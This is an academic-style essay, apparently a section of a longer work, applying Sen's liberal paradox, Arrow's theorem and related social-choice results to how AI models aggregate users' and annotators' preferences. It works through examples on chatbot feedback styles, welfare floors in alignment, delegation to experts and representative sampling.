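The earlier tests don't settle whether Sen's theorem is responsible when a badly built system mixes up users' data, because knowing everyone's preferences would not by itself prevent the mix-up, and disclosure involves two people. Suppose Ana wants her medical history kept private and Ben only wants help with his essay. A state in which Ben gets his help without learning her history satisfies both of them, and neither their rights nor the Pareto condition rules it out. A system that reveals her history to Ben has therefore failed to produce an acceptable state that was possible,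 whereas Sen's paradox arises when there is no such state.

Developers can test for this failure. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) hides private facts about fictional users in files that an AI agent may come across while working. The researchers check whether the agent opens the files and whether any private fact reaches another user's memory. Some kinds of fact are private for one user but not for another, so a single list of forbidden topics isn't enough.

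*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) recommends fixed rules that control which information each person's request can draw on. If the assistant looks up facts in stored records, the system can withhold Ana's before the model writes anything for Ben. The paper warns that protection is much more complicated when developers have also fine-tuned the model on private data.

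## When users care about what the AI does for other people

Giving users separate answers satisfies all of them only if each cares solely about the answers they get themselves. If Ana also cares how Ben's assistant talks to him, giving her frank comments satisfies only part of what she wants.

To see how much Ana has to mind, suppose she gains 1 if her own assistant is frank and w if Ben's is frank. Ben gains 1 if his own is gentle and w if Ana's is gentle. w measures how much each cares about the other's comments compared with their own. As before, the first letter of a state is Ana's style and the second is Ben's, and each has a right over every pair of states that differ only in their own style.

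If both choose freely, the result is FG, which is worth 1 to each of them. The opposite state, GF, is worth w to each. When w is 2, rights and unanimity together rule out every state:

| State | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 3 | 0 | Ben's right, because he prefers FG |
| FG | 1 | 1 | The Pareto condition, because both prefer GF |
| GF | 2 | 2 | Both rights, because Ana prefers FF and Ben prefers GG |
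| GG | 0 | 3 | Ana's right, because she prefers FG |

This has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Ana prefers frank comments for herself whatever Ben gets, and Ben prefers gentle ones for himself whatever Ana gets. Yet both would rather have Ana get gentle comments and Ben get frank ones than have each get their own choice.

When w is below 1, both users prefer FG to GF. Ana may still like FF best and Ben may still like GG best, but there is no state they both prefer to FG, so the Pareto condition doesn't rule it out. (If w is exactly 1, they are indifferent between FG and GF, and the Pareto condition applies only to strict preferences.) Ana and Ben can therefore be nosy without causing a conflict. If w differs between them, a conflict arises only when both values are above 1, meaning that each cares more about the other's comments than about their own.

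Adding users can remove the conflict. Cleo cares only about her own comments and already has the style she likes, so she is indifferent between FG and GF, and the preference for GF is no longer unanimous. But a stronger version of the Pareto condition rejects a state if another is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and it would still reject FG despite Cleo's indifference.

Large groups of nosy people also don't always agree on an alternative. Suppose 500,001 users are like Ana and 500,000 are like Ben, and everyone gains w for each other user who has the style they favour. If all of them swapped styles, 500,000 other users would stop getting the frank comments Ana favours and 500,000 would start getting them, so these changes would cancel out for her. She would also lose her own frank comments, so she would be worse off however large w is. No partial swap would please everyone either.

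### Bombs, addresses and elections

*Aggregation* calls nosy preferences "ubiquitous" in AI systems but gives no figures. Its examples include wanting an AI not to deceive other users, wanting to protect people from their own choices, and wanting others to be treated fairly. Most of these preferences don't produce Sen's cycle by themselves.

Suppose Ben asks for instructions for building a bomb, and Ana wants nobody to have them. They disagree, so no unanimous preference conflicts with a right of Ben's. If the developer had made Ben decisive over what appears on his screen, he would get the instructions under that rule. The objection to this result is that Ben shouldn't have such a right, and we can't use Sen's theorem to decide who should have which rights.

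Private data about other people raises a different problem. Ben asks his assistant for the home address of Dora, who has never used it. If the profile includes only the rankings of users and annotators, Dora's interests count only if somebody like Ana cares about them, so other people's nosiness is useful to her. If the developer includes Dora and gives her a right over who learns her address, while Ben keeps a right over what he reads, both rights cover the same pair of states, one in which Ben gets the address and one in which he doesn't. The rights then clash even without the Pareto condition.

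Political persuasion can produce the full paradox. Suppose Ana and Ben support opposing parties, and each can ask for either a balanced briefing or a one-sided briefing for their own party. Each gains 1 from reading a one-sided briefing and loses 2 if the other reads one, because the other's vote becomes harder to win. If both choose freely, both read one-sided briefings and each gets −1. Each would get 0 if both read balanced briefings, so the Pareto condition rules out the state they freely choose. Their rights rule out the other three states, because each prefers the one-sided briefing whatever the other reads.

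### Meddlesome preferences

In 1975 Julian Blau described an extreme kind of nosiness, which he called meddlesome. Ana is meddlesome if she opposes what Ben wants on a matter of his own, and her ranking places two states that differ only in a matter of her own within the gap between two that differ only in his. Roughly, she cares more about his business than about hers. When w is 2, she ranks the states FF ≻ GF ≻ FG ≻ GG. FF and GF differ only in her own style, and both lie within the gap between FF and FG, which differ only in Ben's. When w is between 0 and 1, GF falls below FG, so she is still nosy but no longer meddlesome.

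If two people each have a right over one pair of states, and the pairs are different, their rights can conflict with the Pareto condition only when both people are meddlesome. A developer could avoid the conflict by ignoring such preference profiles, but people could still have those preferences. The developer could instead suspend the rights of meddlesome people, but Ana would then lose control of her own assistant because of her opinion about Ben's.

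Blau's condition also stops working when a third person has a right. Let Ana be decisive over a and a′, Ben over b and b′, and Cleo over c and c′, and give them these rankings:

- Ana: c′ ≻ a ≻ b′ ≻ c ≻ a′ ≻ b
- Ben: a′ ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ a ≻ b′ ≻ c
- Cleo: b′ ≻ c ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ a

Their rights remove a′, b′ and c′. All three people rank c′ above a, a′ above b and b′ above c, so unanimity removes a, b and c. Each person opposes what the others want, but not strongly enough to be meddlesome by Blau's definition, because in each person's ranking their own pair only partly overlaps with the other two.

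### Preferences that people don't want to count

Sen's own solution limits the Pareto condition rather than rights. In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), he separated having a preference from wanting it to count in a social decision. Ana may prefer GF to FG and still think that Ben's comments are his own business, so she can choose not to have this preference counted. Without it, the preference for GF is not unanimous, and the rule may return FG. One person with Ana's attitude is enough, because unanimity requires everybody.

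This fits Sen's 1970 suggestion that individual liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people's respect for each other's personal choices.

A rule of this kind requires people's rankings of the states and also information about which of their preferences they want to count, which annotators who compare two outputs don't supply. The solution also depends on goodwill. If neither Ana nor Ben is willing to discount any preferences, a developer who ignores their shared preference anyway gives each of them 1 when both would rather have 2, and will have to justify this by something other than what they want.

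### Rights that people waive

Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a right should lapse when using it would set off a chain of events that leaves its holder no better off. Ana has a right to FF over GF. But if she uses it, Ben can use his own right to move from FF to FG, which she likes less than GF. So she waives her right to reject GF. Ben waives his right to move from GF to GG for the same reason, since Ana could then move to FG. Neither user now rejects GF, which gives each of them 2.

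Gibbard's rule derives these waivers from the preference profile, so nobody has to ask Ana whether she agrees. Her assistant becomes gentle because a calculation shows that she would regret insisting on frankness. The calculation requires both users' rankings and the correct list of rights, and a mistake in any of them could take away a right she would have used. Ana also still prefers FF to GF, so if she keeps control of her switch, she can set it to frank as soon as Ben's assistant is frank. The developer therefore has to hold her to a waiver she may never have given.

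### Contracts

Ana and Ben can avoid that objection by making the agreement themselves. She promises to use gentle comments if he promises to use frank ones. Both go from 1 to 2, and neither loses a right, because each chose to give something up. Several critics of Sen have thought that contracts of this kind dissolve the paradox, because they find it odd that someone could have a right but be unable to trade it.

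However, both have a reason to break the contract. Once Ben's assistant is frank, Ana can raise her gain from 2 to 3 by switching hers back to frank. Ben can do the same by switching his back to gentle. If both switch back, they return to FG.

Somebody must therefore enforce the agreement. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a discussion on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that if Lewd reads the book a week after promising not to, the state has to make him pay Prude a penalty, and may have to imprison him if he refuses. In his later replies to the contract solution, Sen similarly objected that enforcing Prude's side of the deal would require checking that he was really reading the book and not just turning the pages, and that such policing would itself threaten liberty.

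Enforcement would be technically easier for Ana and Ben, because a developer could lock both switches and record their settings. But it would be no less intrusive. Ana could not get frank comments if she changed her mind, and Ben would have some claim to know what her assistant tells her.

Sen's other reply was that people might not want such a contract. Ana may prefer GF to FG but be unwilling to bargain over what Ben reads, because she thinks it wrong to use her own choices to control his. In the book example, Prude would have to agree to read something he finds indecent so that Lewd doesn't read it. He might refuse to sign even though he prefers that result.

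In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden (1985) argued that Sen's 1983 defence of the theorem fails. If having rights means controlling one's own choices, the theorem gives no reason to forbid a deal or to impose one. Ana and Ben can set their switches, make offers and turn them down. If they stay at FG even though both prefer GF, nobody has interfered with either of them. So the disagreement is partly about whether leaving people at FG counts as a failure.

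It is also hard to say when a society should refuse to enforce a contract that both sides want. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) tries to find general rules within a framework based on the Pareto principle, without appealing to rights or any value other than welfare. That is difficult because people often take the principle to imply freedom of contract. Ana and Ben's contract benefits both of them and may harm nobody else. But if many people made similar contracts, an employer might start demanding one from every applicant, which would harm applicants who wanted to choose their own assistants.

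### Vote trading

Politicians also make contracts with each other, though they seldom write them down. One member gives up something that matters less to her in return for another's vote on something that matters more. The hostile blog post is right that such deals do more than add up rankings, and they can reach an outcome like GF.

Contracts then run into the same problem as before. Everyone prefers GF to FG, but Ana's right ranks FF above GF, and Ben's ranks FG above FF. A deal that leads to GF doesn't remove this cycle, and the outcome stays at GF only as long as something keeps the parties to their word. In a parliament, legislators may be held to a bargain by the need to make further deals with the same people, or by a single bill that includes both halves of it. Chatbot users are mostly strangers who will never deal with each other again.

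Trades can also hurt people who take no part in them. Suppose a committee of three decides on two features of a shared assistant. If the committee rejects a feature, nothing changes for anyone.

| | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 | −4 | −2 |

In separate votes, the committee rejects each feature by two to one. If the first two members agree to support each other's feature, both pass. The first two members gain 1 each and the third loses 4. So bargaining gives an answer in cases where Sen's conditions allow none, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer respects everybody's private preferences. The third member would have been safer if she could veto whatever affected only her.

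### Disapproval and harm

w doesn't show why Ana cares about Ben's comments. She may disapprove of gentle criticism and think writers should toughen up. Or she and Ben may both have to sign the same report, and she could lose her job over mistakes that gentle comments may leave in his half. The rankings, the value of w and the cycle can be exactly the same in both cases.

Ben's choice remains private if Ana merely disapproves of it, since she loses nothing except the fulfilment of her opinion about how he should live. If his choice is likely to harm her, it is no longer private, and a liberal has little reason to give him the right to decide it alone. Taking that right away also removes the paradox, since only Ana would then have such a right. John Stuart Mill drew a similar line when he argued that society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others.

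Economists who work only with preferences can't make this distinction. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, proposes judging policies by a combination of people's subjective preferences and some idea of their objective interests, and gives conditions under which such a criterion ranks social states as unanimity does. Ana's preference about Ben's comments is the same whether or not she signs the report, but her interests differ.

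The earlier examples fall on different sides of this line. Bomb instructions can kill people who never agreed to the risk, so refusing to give them does more than satisfy Ana. Giving out Dora's address exposes her to anyone who wants to find her. But if Ana objects to Ben's assistant writing him erotic stories about imaginary adults, her objection is probably mere disapproval, however strong.

It is harder to say whether political persuasion is a private matter. Ben's vote helps choose the government Ana lives under, so his one-sided briefing may affect her. But if that made the briefing her business, what he reads in the newspaper and hears from his friends would be her business too. Deception would be a better reason to restrict an AI, as would someone using it to send thousands of unsolicited messages to voters. Ben's request for the best arguments for his own party involves neither.

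People also have an incentive to describe disapproval as harm, since harm is a stronger reason for restricting someone else. *Aggregation* lists psychological harm and paternalism among its examples of what nosy preferences can be about. Ana may sincerely be upset that Ben gets gentle comments. But if being upset were enough to count as being harmed, Ana could take away any of Ben's private choices by disapproving of it strongly enough.

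### Limiting harm in a shared model

When a decision has to be shared, a developer may want to limit how much anyone loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the model that maximizes average welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a chosen floor.

Like Dai and Fleisig, they describe options by their features and people by the weights they put on those features. The developer estimates person n's weights, θₙ, from that person's own choices. A question offers two options, and α is the difference between their features. If the model chooses the first option with probability p, its *impact*, ψ, is the average of α(p − ½) over all the questions it will face. Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A model that always tosses a coin has an impact of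 0, so everyone's welfare is 0, and "harm" means welfare below 0.

Welfare is linear in ψ, and the impacts that a model can have form a convex shape with flat sides. Finding the best model under a set of floors is therefore a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve easily. The solution gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their floor and leaves everyone else's weight unchanged.

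A case with one question shows what the floor does. Suppose a shared assistant must choose between frank and gentle comments. Ana gains 3 if it is frank rather than gentle, and Ben loses 1:

| Floor | Chance of frank comments | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 75% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A coin toss always meets a floor of 0. But when there is only one question and two people want opposite things on it, a coin toss is the only way to meet that floor.

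Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider floors for groups. These use the group's combined preferences, so a group can be above its floor while some of its members do badly. Under another version, people accept some personal loss if the benefit to society is large enough. A third limits how much everybody else may lose to accommodate one person, which reduces the influence of people whose demands heavily burden others.

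They tested the method on choices that real people had made in four areas. The last column below comes from a revised version of the paper and concerns a different method, a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random for each question and decides as that person would. The column shows how much of the highest possible average welfare this method loses.

| Data set | What people compared | People and choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
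|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | About 400 choices each | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot answers | 2,387 people, at least 20 choices each | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 19 people, 45 choices each | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | People with 100 to 500 choices each | 41.8% |

The random dictatorship matters because it resembles ordinary training. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained by RLHF has the same impact as picking a random annotator for each question and following that annotator's choice. The losses were smallest where majorities were largest.

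In the reported results on the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators did worse without a harm floor than they would have done with a coin toss. This happened under RLHF, under the random dictatorship, and even under the model with the highest average welfare. With a floor, nobody fell below it, but average welfare dropped, and it dropped further as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

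It is less certain who those people are. The revised version twice estimated how much each person's participation affects everyone else, using a random half of that person's choices each time. On Community Alignment, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. The welfare results were more robust, since allowing for more complicated preferences changed average welfare by at most 4% on any data set.

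The floors don't distinguish disapproval from harm. Welfare here is the satisfaction of preferences, so a person who hates what the model tells others can fall below the floor and get extra weight, just like a person the model injures. A fixed floor can also reward exaggeration. In the example with a floor of −0.25, if Ben pretends to lose 2 instead of 1, the chance of frank comments falls from 75% to 62.5%, and his true welfare rises from −0.25 to −0.125.

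A welfare floor is also not a right in Sen's sense. It limits how much Ben can lose in total across all questions, but it doesn't make him decisive over any of them. The model can override him on the question he considers most private, as long as it makes up for this on other questions.

### How nosy people are

These data sets also contain some evidence that many people have nosy preferences, in the form of settled views about how an algorithm should treat strangers. In the kidney, food and trolley cases, people mainly chose what should happen to others, and their choices were often consistent. Using a person's other choices, the revised paper correctly predicted 87.8% of kidney choices, 79.5% of food choices and 60.1% of trolley choices, where guessing would get half right. When people in the kidney study saw the same question again, they changed their answer only 6.9% of the time.

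But they give up nothing by making these choices. Someone may have a firm opinion about which stranger should get a kidney and still be unwilling to sacrifice anything for it, so we can't tell from the answers whether w is 0.01 or 2.

Community Alignment (2025) is closer to Ana and Ben's case. It contains over 200,000 comparisons of chatbot answers by more than 3,000 people in five countries. They disagreed about whether particular features of an answer are good or bad, as well as about how much those features matter. However, a person who marks a gentle answer as better may want gentle answers just for themselves or for everybody, and the comparison looks the same either way. A poll on whether an AI should refuse certain requests would have a similar problem, because the answers would mix disapproval with fear of harm and wouldn't show what people would give up to get their way.

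A survey to find out whether w is above 1 would have to make people weigh how their own assistant behaves against how somebody else's does. It could ask Ana whether she would accept gentle comments on her own work if that meant Ben had to get frank ones. If one user in ten said yes, and users were matched at random, both users would say yes in only about one in a hundred pairs with opposite tastes. In the other 99, letting each user choose would satisfy both their rights and the Pareto condition.

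## Delegating to experts and choosing representatives

Voters in democracies elect representatives, who appoint officials, consult experts and bargain with one another. Democracies rarely survey everyone on an issue. If Sen's theorem covered only rules that add up everyone's rankings directly, it would have little bearing on working institutions or on an AI developer who copied them. *Abilash Mishra on AI & Social Choice theory* makes this objection to Mishra, and more careful writers support its premise.

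A very simple society can vote on each public question, as Wills-Johnson (2008) explains in *Delegation or Abrogation*. As the questions multiply, the community picks some of its members to decide them full-time. When even a full-time parliament can't keep up, it passes laws that set goals for agencies and leaves the decisions to them. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, objects that standard models of social choice treat issues one at a time and assume complete information about everyone's preferences, which no large electorate can supply. AI developers have the same difficulty. At ten seconds each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about 278 hours, and people can ask a chatbot far more than 100,000 questions.

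The blog post also suggests that a voting rule could give particular people vetoes over particular actions. This doesn't avoid the theorem, because a right in Sen's sense is already a kind of veto. A rule that gives two people a veto each can produce the paradox.

### Who counts as a dictator

Mishra writes that a rule satisfying Arrow's other conditions must let a single annotator make every decision. The blog post replies that, by this standard, an ordinary man who happened to vote for the winner every time would be a dictator. The post is right that democracies with elected leaders are not dictatorships in Arrow's sense, but it gets his definition wrong.

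Person d is a dictator if, for every profile in the rule's domain and every two options x and y, society ranks x above y whenever d strictly prefers x to y. The man in the example isn't a dictator, because he has been on the winning side only in the elections that took place. Suppose he was one of 60 people who voted for x, while 40 voted for y. If he alone had changed his mind, x would still have won, by 59 to 41, and he would have been on the losing side. A prime minister isn't a dictator either, even if she gets her way on everything while in office, because voters with other preferences would have elected somebody else.

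The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aanund Hylland's similar point that, in a single profile, a person may agree with society on every issue by luck, and the process can still be perfectly democratic. The encyclopedia also describes Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is closest to him. Anything Zelig wants therefore has at least two votes, so he meets Arrow's definition of a dictator although he leads nobody. This can happen only because some profiles never occur on that committee. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator has to win even when everybody else disagrees.

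Arrow's theorem still applies to an election and the elected government taken together. Suppose Pat ranks three policies x ≻ y ≻ z, Quinn ranks them z ≻ y ≻ x, and the winner's ranking becomes official. Everyone votes for the candidate whose favourite policy they rank higher. Neither candidate is a dictator, since either can lose, and any unanimous preference becomes official because the winner shares it. But the arrangement violates independence. If enough voters move z from the bottom of their rankings to the top, Quinn replaces Pat and the official ranking of x and y reverses, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

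### What a parliament can't change

Sen's conditions also apply to an institution's results, however it reaches them. Suppose Prude and Lewd's village elects a council, the council appoints a librarian, and the librarian decides who gets the book after weeks of negotiation. She can still only give it to Prude, give it to Lewd or keep it, and each of these outcomes violates either one man's right or a preference that both men share.

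Politics may be so unpredictable that the same preferences lead to different results on different days. The village would then have no social choice rule in the strict sense, but every possible result would still be one of the three. So the theorem applies to more than direct votes, if we mean rights in Sen's sense. If a right is control over one's own switch, a parliament can grant it to everybody, though they may then end up with one outcome when they would all prefer another.

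Representatives can strike bargains, which somebody has to enforce, but they might also help by refusing to pass on their voters' nosier wishes. If Lewd's representative cares whether Lewd can read the book but not whether Prude does, the council has no unanimous preference to set against the two men's rights. It can then let Lewd read the book without any conflict among its members. Both men still prefer that Prude read it instead. The council has ignored part of what they want, as Sen's own solution does, and it needs to justify this by something other than their preferences.

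### Dividing authority among expert units

Delegating every decision to one expert avoids Sen's conflict, just as giving rights only to Ann does, but organisations usually can't work that way. *Horizontal dilemmas* (1992), a chapter of Gary Miller's book *Managerial Dilemmas*, argues that nobody knows enough to direct everyone else in a firm as if they were robots, so specialists' knowledge inevitably disperses power. The chapter opens with John Aldrich's 1977 remark that if individuals keep any discretionary power to restrict outcomes, "we must either give up Pareto optimality or acyclicity".

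Thomas Hammond and Miller had developed this idea in a 1985 article, *A Social Choice Perspective on Authority and Expertise in Bureaucracy*, which applied Sen's theorem to authority divided among expert units. The units replace the people with private spheres, so two units, each with authority over one pair of policies, are enough to create the conflict with unanimity.

A company that runs a medical chatbot could meet this problem. Suppose its clinical team decides whether the chatbot states doses or refers users to a pharmacist, while its privacy team decides whether to keep or delete the conversations. The clinicians would like to state doses, but they care more about keeping records, so that they can find dangerous mistakes. The privacy team would like to delete everything, but cares more about keeping doses out of the chatbot, because people who ask about them reveal their illnesses.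 With a gain of 1 for the lesser wish and 2 for the greater one, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Clinical team's gain | Privacy team's gain |
|---|---|---|
| State doses, keep records | 3 | 0 |
| State doses, delete records | 1 | 1 |
| Refer users, keep records | 2 | 2 |
| Refer users, delete records | 0 | 3 |

If each team decides its own question, the chatbot states doses and the company deletes the records. Both teams would prefer that the chatbot refer users and the company keep the records. If everyone else at the company has the same preference, respecting the teams' authority means going against what everyone there prefers.

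The two teams conflict because each cares about what the other controls, as good experts often should, and nobody's private life is at stake. A director could impose the policy that both teams prefer, but if she could do this whenever she liked, the teams would only be advising her. It might be better to let her step in only when both teams ask. Colleagues, like legislators, also have a reason to keep their bargains. Organisations can therefore often cope with the paradox, though they can't rule it out in advance.

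Delegation also leaves some choices that expertise can't settle. Wills-Johnson describes how Australia's economic regulator sets prices for monopolies that own infrastructure. It has to forecast costs, and several forecasts may fit the same data. He compares this to guessing the next number after 1, 3, 5 and 7. Most people would say 9, but the formula 2t − 1 + (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)(t − 4)/24 also gives the first four numbers and makes the fifth 10. People who prefer simple formulas would choose 9, and Wills-Johnson argues that officials similarly rely on their own preferences when the data don't settle the matter. Delegation then moves a social choice from parliament to the agency, where it may still be a social choice.

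His use of Arrow's theorem to draw out the consequences seems less convincing for an official who works alone, because she has nobody else's preferences to combine with hers. But his observation about forecasts applies to annotators. Even if a developer instructs them to prefer harmless answers, they still have to decide what "harmless" means in cases the instructions don't cover.

### When experts judge propositions

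Experts mostly answer questions of fact instead of ranking policies. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, extended Sen's theorem to such judgments. In their example, a committee considers three propositions:

- a: Carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold.
- a → b: If emissions are above the threshold, there will be global warming.
- b: There will be global warming.

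Half the members are experts on a, and the other half are experts on a → b. The committee lets each half settle the proposition it knows about, and also promises to respect unanimous judgments. The members judge as follows:

| Proposition | Experts on a | Experts on a → b | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Accept | Reject | The experts on a |
| a → b | Reject | Accept | The experts on a → b |
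| b | Reject | Reject | The unanimous vote |

Although each member is consistent, the committee must make three judgments that contradict one another: it must accept a on the authority of one half of its members, accept a → b on the authority of the other half, and reject b because every member rejects it.

For the general result, Dietrich and List define a person as decisive about a proposition if the group accepts it exactly when that person does, and likewise for its negation. They call two propositions conditionally dependent if some answer to the first, some answer to the second and a set Y of other judgments are jointly inconsistent, although Y is consistent with either answer alone. In the committee's case, Y contains only the judgment that there will be no global warming. An agenda, meaning the set of propositions the group has to judge, is connected if every two propositions on it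 are conditionally dependent. For a connected agenda, no procedure has all of these properties:

- It works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
- It makes at least two people decisive, each about at least one proposition and its negation.
- It accepts every proposition that everybody accepts.
- Its collective judgments are always consistent.

To prove this, let Ann be decisive about p and Bob about q. Choose an answer to p, an answer to q and a set Y that are inconsistent together, although Y is consistent with each answer separately. Ann accepts Y and the answer to p, Bob accepts Y and the answer to q, and everybody else accepts Y and one of the answers. The group must then accept both answers and Y, which is a contradiction. If the agenda isn't connected, some procedure has all four properties.

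The result also holds for committees and panels. Dietrich and List replace the two people with two groups that have no members in common, and require only that each group settles its proposition when its members all agree. This limited authority is enough to produce the contradiction, so a parliament that delegates linked questions to two agencies faces a version of Sen's problem. Sen's original theorem is the special case in which the propositions are claims that one state is preferable to another.

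Agreement about a proposition can mean less than agreement about two states, though, because people may accept the proposition for opposite reasons. In a version of the Prude and Lewd story with two copies of the book, both men accept that if Lewd reads it, Prude should too. Similarly, suppose Ana wants the writing assistant to be frank with both herself and Ben, while Ben wants it to be gentle with both. They can both accept "if it is frank with Ana, it should be frank with Ben", Ana because she wants both parts to be true and Ben because he wants neither to be. If each controls the comments they receive, Ana gets frank ones and Ben gets gentle ones, which contradicts the proposition. Yet there may be no state that both of them prefer to this one. The outcome can therefore violate Dietrich and List's unanimity condition without violating Sen's Pareto condition, and the unanimity condition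 is easier to give up.

The climate committee's agreement is also hollow, because each half rejects b over a question on which the other half are the experts. One half doubts the link between emissions and warming, and the other doubts that emissions are high. If each half is 90% likely to be right about its own question, there is at least an 80% chance that both are right and everyone is wrong about b. The committee should then probably trust its experts and overrule its unanimous vote. If the experts are only 60% likely to be right, that minimum drops to 20%, and the case for overruling everyone is much weaker.

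Dietrich and List leave open whether expert rights or unanimity would be better at finding the truth, because the answer depends on how competent the members are and whether their errors are related. For private choices, they argue, the question is how heavily liberty should weigh against democratic principles, which is a question of values. No fact about Ana's frank comments would show that Ben is wrong to dislike them, whereas facts could show that he is wrong about emissions.

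This difference also affects one way out of the paradox, which disappears if at least one member defers to everyone else within their fields. For example, an emissions expert who accepts a and trusts the experts on a → b will also accept b, so the committee no longer rejects b unanimously. A sensible non-expert has a reason to defer in this way. In private matters, the equivalent is wanting each other person to have whatever they want for themselves. Some people do want this, but a developer can't call those who don't irrational.

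The group can also avoid the conflict if one person has no opinion about other people's matters, as long as the rights are consistent with one another and the group may leave some propositions undecided. Another solution is to give people rights only over propositions that don't depend on each other, even when combined with the rest of the agenda. Dietrich and List compare this to people living on separate Robinson Crusoe islands, and think such independence is rare in real collective decisions.

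### A party can win and lose on every issue

Elections avoid dividing authority among experts, but they tie questions together. In Ostrogorski's paradox, named after an early critic of political parties, five voters choose between parties X and Y. The parties disagree on three issues, which all the voters consider equally important, and each voter supports the party they agree with more often:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Vote |
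|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | X | X |
| Ben | X | Y | X | X |
| Cleo | X | X | Y | X |
| Dan | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Eve | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

X wins the election, although on each issue most voters prefer Y's position. Dan and Eve agree with Y about everything, but each has only one vote. Ana, Ben and Cleo vote for X, and their ballots don't record the issue on which each of them disagrees with X.

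Nobody's rights are involved so far, but they would be if the issues were how the writing assistant should comment on Ana's work, on Ben's and on Cleo's. X promises gentle comments for all three, and Y promises frank ones. Ana, Ben and Cleo each think that they can handle frank comments but that the other two can't. Dan and Eve, who don't use the assistant, believe frankness is good for writers. The table then describes everybody's preferences, and X's victory gives Ana, Ben and Cleo gentle comments that none of them wanted for themselves.

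If all three had chosen for themselves, they would have received frank comments, which would have been a better result. It would have respected each person's right over their own comments and satisfied the Pareto condition, since Dan and Eve prefer it to every other state. Sen's conditions therefore don't conflict for these five voters, but the election still overrode three private choices, including those of everyone who voted for the winner.

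Without Dan and Eve, Sen's paradox returns. Ana, Ben and Cleo each agree with X on two issues and with Y on only one, so they all prefer gentle comments for everybody to frank comments for everybody. If they choose for themselves, they still all get frank comments. An elected representative of the three could give them the outcome they all prefer, but only by overruling each person's choice about their own work.

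### Sampling people and questions

Qiu models a different kind of representation, which includes both juries and the training of language models. There may be infinitely many issues, each with N possible outcomes, and some issues are more important than others. A representative procedure receives only a finite sample. Each item in the sample pairs one issue, drawn with a probability that reflects its importance, with one randomly chosen person's ranking of the outcomes on that issue. From this sample, the procedure has to produce a ranking for every issue, including issues outside the sample.

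It also has to choose from a limited set of policies. For a government, these might be the combinations of projects that can go ahead together, and for an AI developer they are the behaviours a language model can learn.

When each issue has two outcomes, Qiu measures a policy by the average share of people who agree with it, giving more weight to important issues. He borrows a result from statistical learning theory to show how large a sample has to be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agreement in the sample is within ε of the agreement in the population for every permitted policy at once, provided that the number of sampled items is at least

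(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the permitted policies are. It is the largest number of issues on which they can produce every possible combination of answers. Two parties with opposite positions on all three issues give V = 1. If a government could combine any positions on those issues, V would be 3.

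Halving the permitted error requires more than four times as many items. More flexible policies also require more items, because they can fit the sampled opinions closely and still suit the population badly. Qiu compares this with candidates who tailor their messages to a few prominent issues, so voters must watch more debates to learn what they stand for.

The policy chosen by majority then falls short of the best permitted policy by at most 2ε. If the best permitted policy agrees with people 80% of the time and ε is 0.02, the chosen policy agrees with them at least 76% of the time.

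This kind of sampling can also avoid Ostrogorski's paradox. Of the fifteen opinions in the table, one for each voter on each issue, nine (60%) agree with Y and six with X. With a large enough sample, the procedure would choose Y, although X wins the election. Asking people about each issue separately therefore gives Ana, Ben and Cleo the frank comments they want for themselves.

But it does so only because Dan and Eve happen to agree with them. If Dan and Eve wanted gentle comments for everyone, four of the five voters would favour gentle comments for Ana, and likewise for Ben and Cleo. The sample would show 80% agreement with X, and more data would only increase the statistical confidence in a result that overrules all three writers.

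As in ordinary RLHF, the procedure also has no information about who gave each ranking. Suppose 1,000 users each have one private issue, and people and issues are drawn at random with equal probability. On average, only one opinion in a thousand will come from the person the issue belongs to, and the procedure can't give that opinion extra weight.

Representation doesn't avoid Arrow's problem either. Qiu proves that when each issue has at least three outcomes and every combination of rankings is permitted, no representative procedure can satisfy three conditions at once: probabilistic versions of Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions, and a convergence condition, which roughly requires the result to settle down as the sample grows. A second theorem covers cases in which the choice on one issue limits the choices on others, and there the impossibility depends on a cyclical structure in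 at least one issue. Neither theorem includes individual rights, so neither proves nor refutes Mishra's application of Sen.

### Annotators as experts and as legislators

The objection from democratic practice assumes that developers know what they are delegating. Coyne argues that developers often don't make clear whether annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgments, supply evidence or exercise authority. Annotators with authority can make decisions that bind a developer who disagrees.

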